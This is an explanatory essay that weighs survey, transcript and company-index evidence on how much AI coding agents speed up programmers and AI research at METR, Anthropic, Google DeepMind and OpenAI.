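Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical work, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. They had been programming for 12 years on average, but using coding agents for only seven months. METR asked how much faster AI made their work and, in three ways, how much more valuable AI made it. One question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

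The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR designed two of the value questions to give matching answers, but the answers differed, so part of that range probably comes from the wording.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about that time, the 16 programmers in METR's first trial similarly believed that AI saved them 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast. The trial found that they worked about 0.84 times as fast. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, the doubling they reported for March 2026 would be a gain of about a third. But there is little reason to expect the same error from different people answering a different question about better tools, so this calculation is a reason for caution about the survey's figure rather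 than a corrected estimate.

The results may also depend on who answered. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff know about the 2025 result and have adjusted their answers towards the truth, though it accepts that they may have adjusted too far or do different work. Selection could also explain some of the gap, if the 2% who replied to an email were unusually keen on AI and so reported larger gains than METR's staff, who were asked by their own employer.

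METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It judged that a third person had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this had raised the quantity of work more than its value.

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers and researchers may be less attached to the tools, but the 2025 trial doesn't support relying on outsiders, because the economists' and machine learning specialists' estimates were less accurate than the programmers'. A manager who sees a team's finished work every week might do better, but nobody has yet compared managers' answers with the results of a randomized trial.

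Survey results can depend heavily on the question asked. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 responses from developers at the bank BNY Mellon, where 86% were satisfied with Copilot but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so differences in reported time savings account for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction.

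Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. The 95 who answered both times consistently felt more productive, but their concentration and mental effort got worse. Both surveys were open only to people currently using AI assistants, so they excluded engineers who had tried one and given up by the second round, the people most likely to report no benefit.

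### Three times the speed, twice the value

The gap between the survey's answers on speed and value need not be a mistake. METR (2026) gives an example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and writing pull requests. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the two counts, so a balance is worth more than a lot of one and little of the other. AI lets the engineer write pull requests five times as fast but doesn't change how fast they write documents.

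| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per pull request | 5 | 1 |
| A day's work | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Value | 1.79 | 4 |

Without AI, the second day's work would take 24 hours, with 4 for the documents and 20 for the pull requests. The engineer did it in 8, and can truthfully report working three times as fast, but the value of the work rose only by a factor of 2.2. Without AI, the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on those four pull requests, because that time was worth more on other work.

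*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) mathematically models a person who chooses tasks to get the most value from a fixed amount of time. Real people choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were mistaken about that. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the order, leaving a smaller gain on the new tasks than on the old ones.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR's own staff, such as building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Either might take days by hand, and someone who honestly answers a survey question about speed would count all those days as saved.

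### Seven people's transcripts

In another study, METR replaced the workers' own estimates with a model's. Its author collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions with the agent Claude Code, which seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026, and calculated for each person and day

$$\text{time savings factor} = \frac{\text{estimated time without AI}}{\text{estimated time with AI}}$$

To measure time with AI, the author divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each one in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was running several agents, which avoids the double counting that affected METR's second trial. To estimate time without AI, the author used one model to shorten the transcripts and another, GPT-5, to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same successful output.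 The author instructed GPT-5 to leave out failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across people. The author calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made these people, mainly because they include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. One employee judged that three and a half of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If, for example, this person spent 10 hours with the agent on work that would have taken 40 by hand, the factor would be 4, but only about 21 of the 40 hours would be work they would have done anyway. The true gain would be about 2.1 times if the extra work was worthless, and 4 times only if it was as valuable per hour as the rest.

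The factor also covers only the part of the day spent with Claude Code. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four hours does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, or 2.5 times as much. GPT-5 also probably overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates were longer than people's for most of the sessions the author checked, partly because it tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining.

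The bound is soft because some errors could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, the transcripts leave out help from chat windows and other tools, which might benefit a person more than Claude Code does, though the author doubts this was true for any of the seven.

The check on GPT-5 compared its answers with 34 estimates by METR staff, and they were typically within a factor of two or three. This check was weaker than it looks because nobody had timed the work being done by hand, so the staff could only estimate how long it would have taken. The programmers in the 2025 trial may have misjudged that time. If METR's staff misjudge it too, a model that agrees with them will be wrong in the same direction.

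The ten-minute windows may also miss time spent checking. If a person sends an instruction at 10:00, reads the agent's code for half an hour and replies at 10:30, the count leaves out 20 minutes of reading. That makes the agent look faster. METR had seen in its screen recordings that reviewing AI output was one of the things that took up time.

The employee with the factor of 13 kept an average of 2.3 agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. METR timed one task at a time in its trials, so it may have missed a gain from running agents in parallel. But with only seven people, the pattern could easily be due to the kind of work that employee does. The extra tasks that parallel agents finish may also be the least valuable ones. The author suggests testing the method alongside a randomized trial to show how far the factors exceed the measured effect.

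### Eight times as much code

AI companies have much larger records, but these mostly count output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, in a note whose conclusions some of his METR colleagues dispute, tries to work out how much more research that represents. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and now produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, a standard economic model puts their total output at

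$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times the old level, taking β as one half. The model assumes a moderate ability to make up for a shortage of other work with extra code. Kwa finds that relaxing this hardly changes the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so they must be coding more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much. That frees so much time for everything else that their output still rises about 2.75 times.

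The answer is much more sensitive to what the code is worth. Kwa estimates that programmers in METR's 2025 trial added 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code to a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's figure is inflated to the same degree, the formula gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.6 times. The result is also sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 because most people he asks find that reasonable. With β at 0.3, the gain falls to 1.9 times. His central estimate is 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. He may be right, but his estimate relies on counting lines of code, a measure that had already overstated the benefit of Copilot.

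More code also means more to review and repair. *Vibe Coding* reports on data from the company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, faults per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. These are percentage increases, so a rare kind of incident can grow fast and still do little harm. AI use was not randomly assigned, so teams that adopted it heavily may have been taking on riskier work anyway.

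### A faster year at Anthropic

METR had long been sceptical of Anthropic employees' reports about their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to the company's internal data and could look for better evidence.

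METR published the results on 5 November, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the main ones at length. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

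Unlike the quantities in the trials, this one is the speed at which a company's products improve. That depends on computing power, data and ideas as well as on how fast people work, so a large gain for each researcher can produce a much smaller one for the company. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which, if computing power stays the same, the company's speedup is the researchers' speedup raised to the power 0.55. By that formula, a company moves twice as fast when its researchers are 3.5 times as productive.

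Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls, those with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would mean nearly four times the pace of progress, which is above the top of METR's range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. The respondents may also have judged their speedup correctly, but on tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

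The index avoids self-report, but the comparison has no control group, such as a similar company developing the same models without AI. It compares Anthropic's past year with its earlier years, much as the ChatGPT trial compared people's loneliness at the end of a month with their loneliness at the start. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models, the most obvious alternative explanation. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration, and that the index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check.

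Outsiders can check only part of this, because they can test only the models Anthropic has released. Looking at those alone, thezvi points out, someone could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The case for a steady acceleration depends on unreleased models. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from Anthropic's published 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

Anthropic could also remove anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it disclosed that they did. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to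 check. In his full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too.

Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. The organization takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, and thezvi notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Both are reasons to take the conclusion seriously, but they don't make up for the fact that nobody else can examine the evidence.

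### Google DeepMind finds no significant speedup

Three weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, finding no significant acceleration of the company's AI research. The report's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026).

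| | METR on Anthropic | Google DeepMind on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Internal index of 92 tests |
| Periods compared | Before and after October 2025 | Before and after 1 April 2026 |
| Recent growth relative to earlier growth | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Staff consulted | About 15 interviews, informal polls | Survey of 12 senior staff |
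| Main explanation for recent gains | Use of AI in research | More investment and computing power |

The second rate is 30% higher than the first. Google DeepMind could not distinguish that difference from chance, but it had only about half a year of data after April, and the small Copilot trials had already shown that a non-significant result does not rule out an effect. METR would not have been surprised to find a 30% acceleration at Anthropic, so the two companies may differ less than the headlines suggest. It is impossible to say how much less, because the indexes use different tests and the comparisons start at different dates.

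According to the report, AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of the changes. Both figures can be true because a change counts as fully delegated only if an agent does all of it. The share of fully delegated changes rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

The company's leaders have sounded more confident than its October report. In an interview published on 30 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Things may have changed since September, and the company had released further models by the time of the interview. But Mint's account includes no measurements, while the October report does, although outsiders have to rely on Google DeepMind's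 own scoring.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

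That answer shows how much researchers value agents, but it was hypothetical. METR had asked a similar question in its own survey, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than they earned. To improve the survey, it proposes actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, with a known probability, so that a careless answer could have real consequences for them.

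### Index scores and useful work

The indexes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are useful only if higher scores mean better work. METR notes in its survey report that benchmarks may cover only a narrow range of tasks, particularly those that are easy to grade, and that there are often concerns that they overestimate what models can do in ordinary use. Much of research is hard to grade. According to iXBT, Google DeepMind still relies on people to choose research directions, design experiments and diagnose problems in training.

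An index built from easily graded tasks can therefore rise faster than the usefulness of the models it measures. METR's finding that Anthropic's index is growing 1.9 times as fast doesn't show that its models' usefulness to researchers is growing 1.9 times as fast.

METR's transcript study suggests using transcripts alongside benchmarks, because they record the messy tasks people actually work on. But people mostly give an agent tasks they expect it to manage, so a high success rate in transcripts would reveal little about how well it would do on other tasks.
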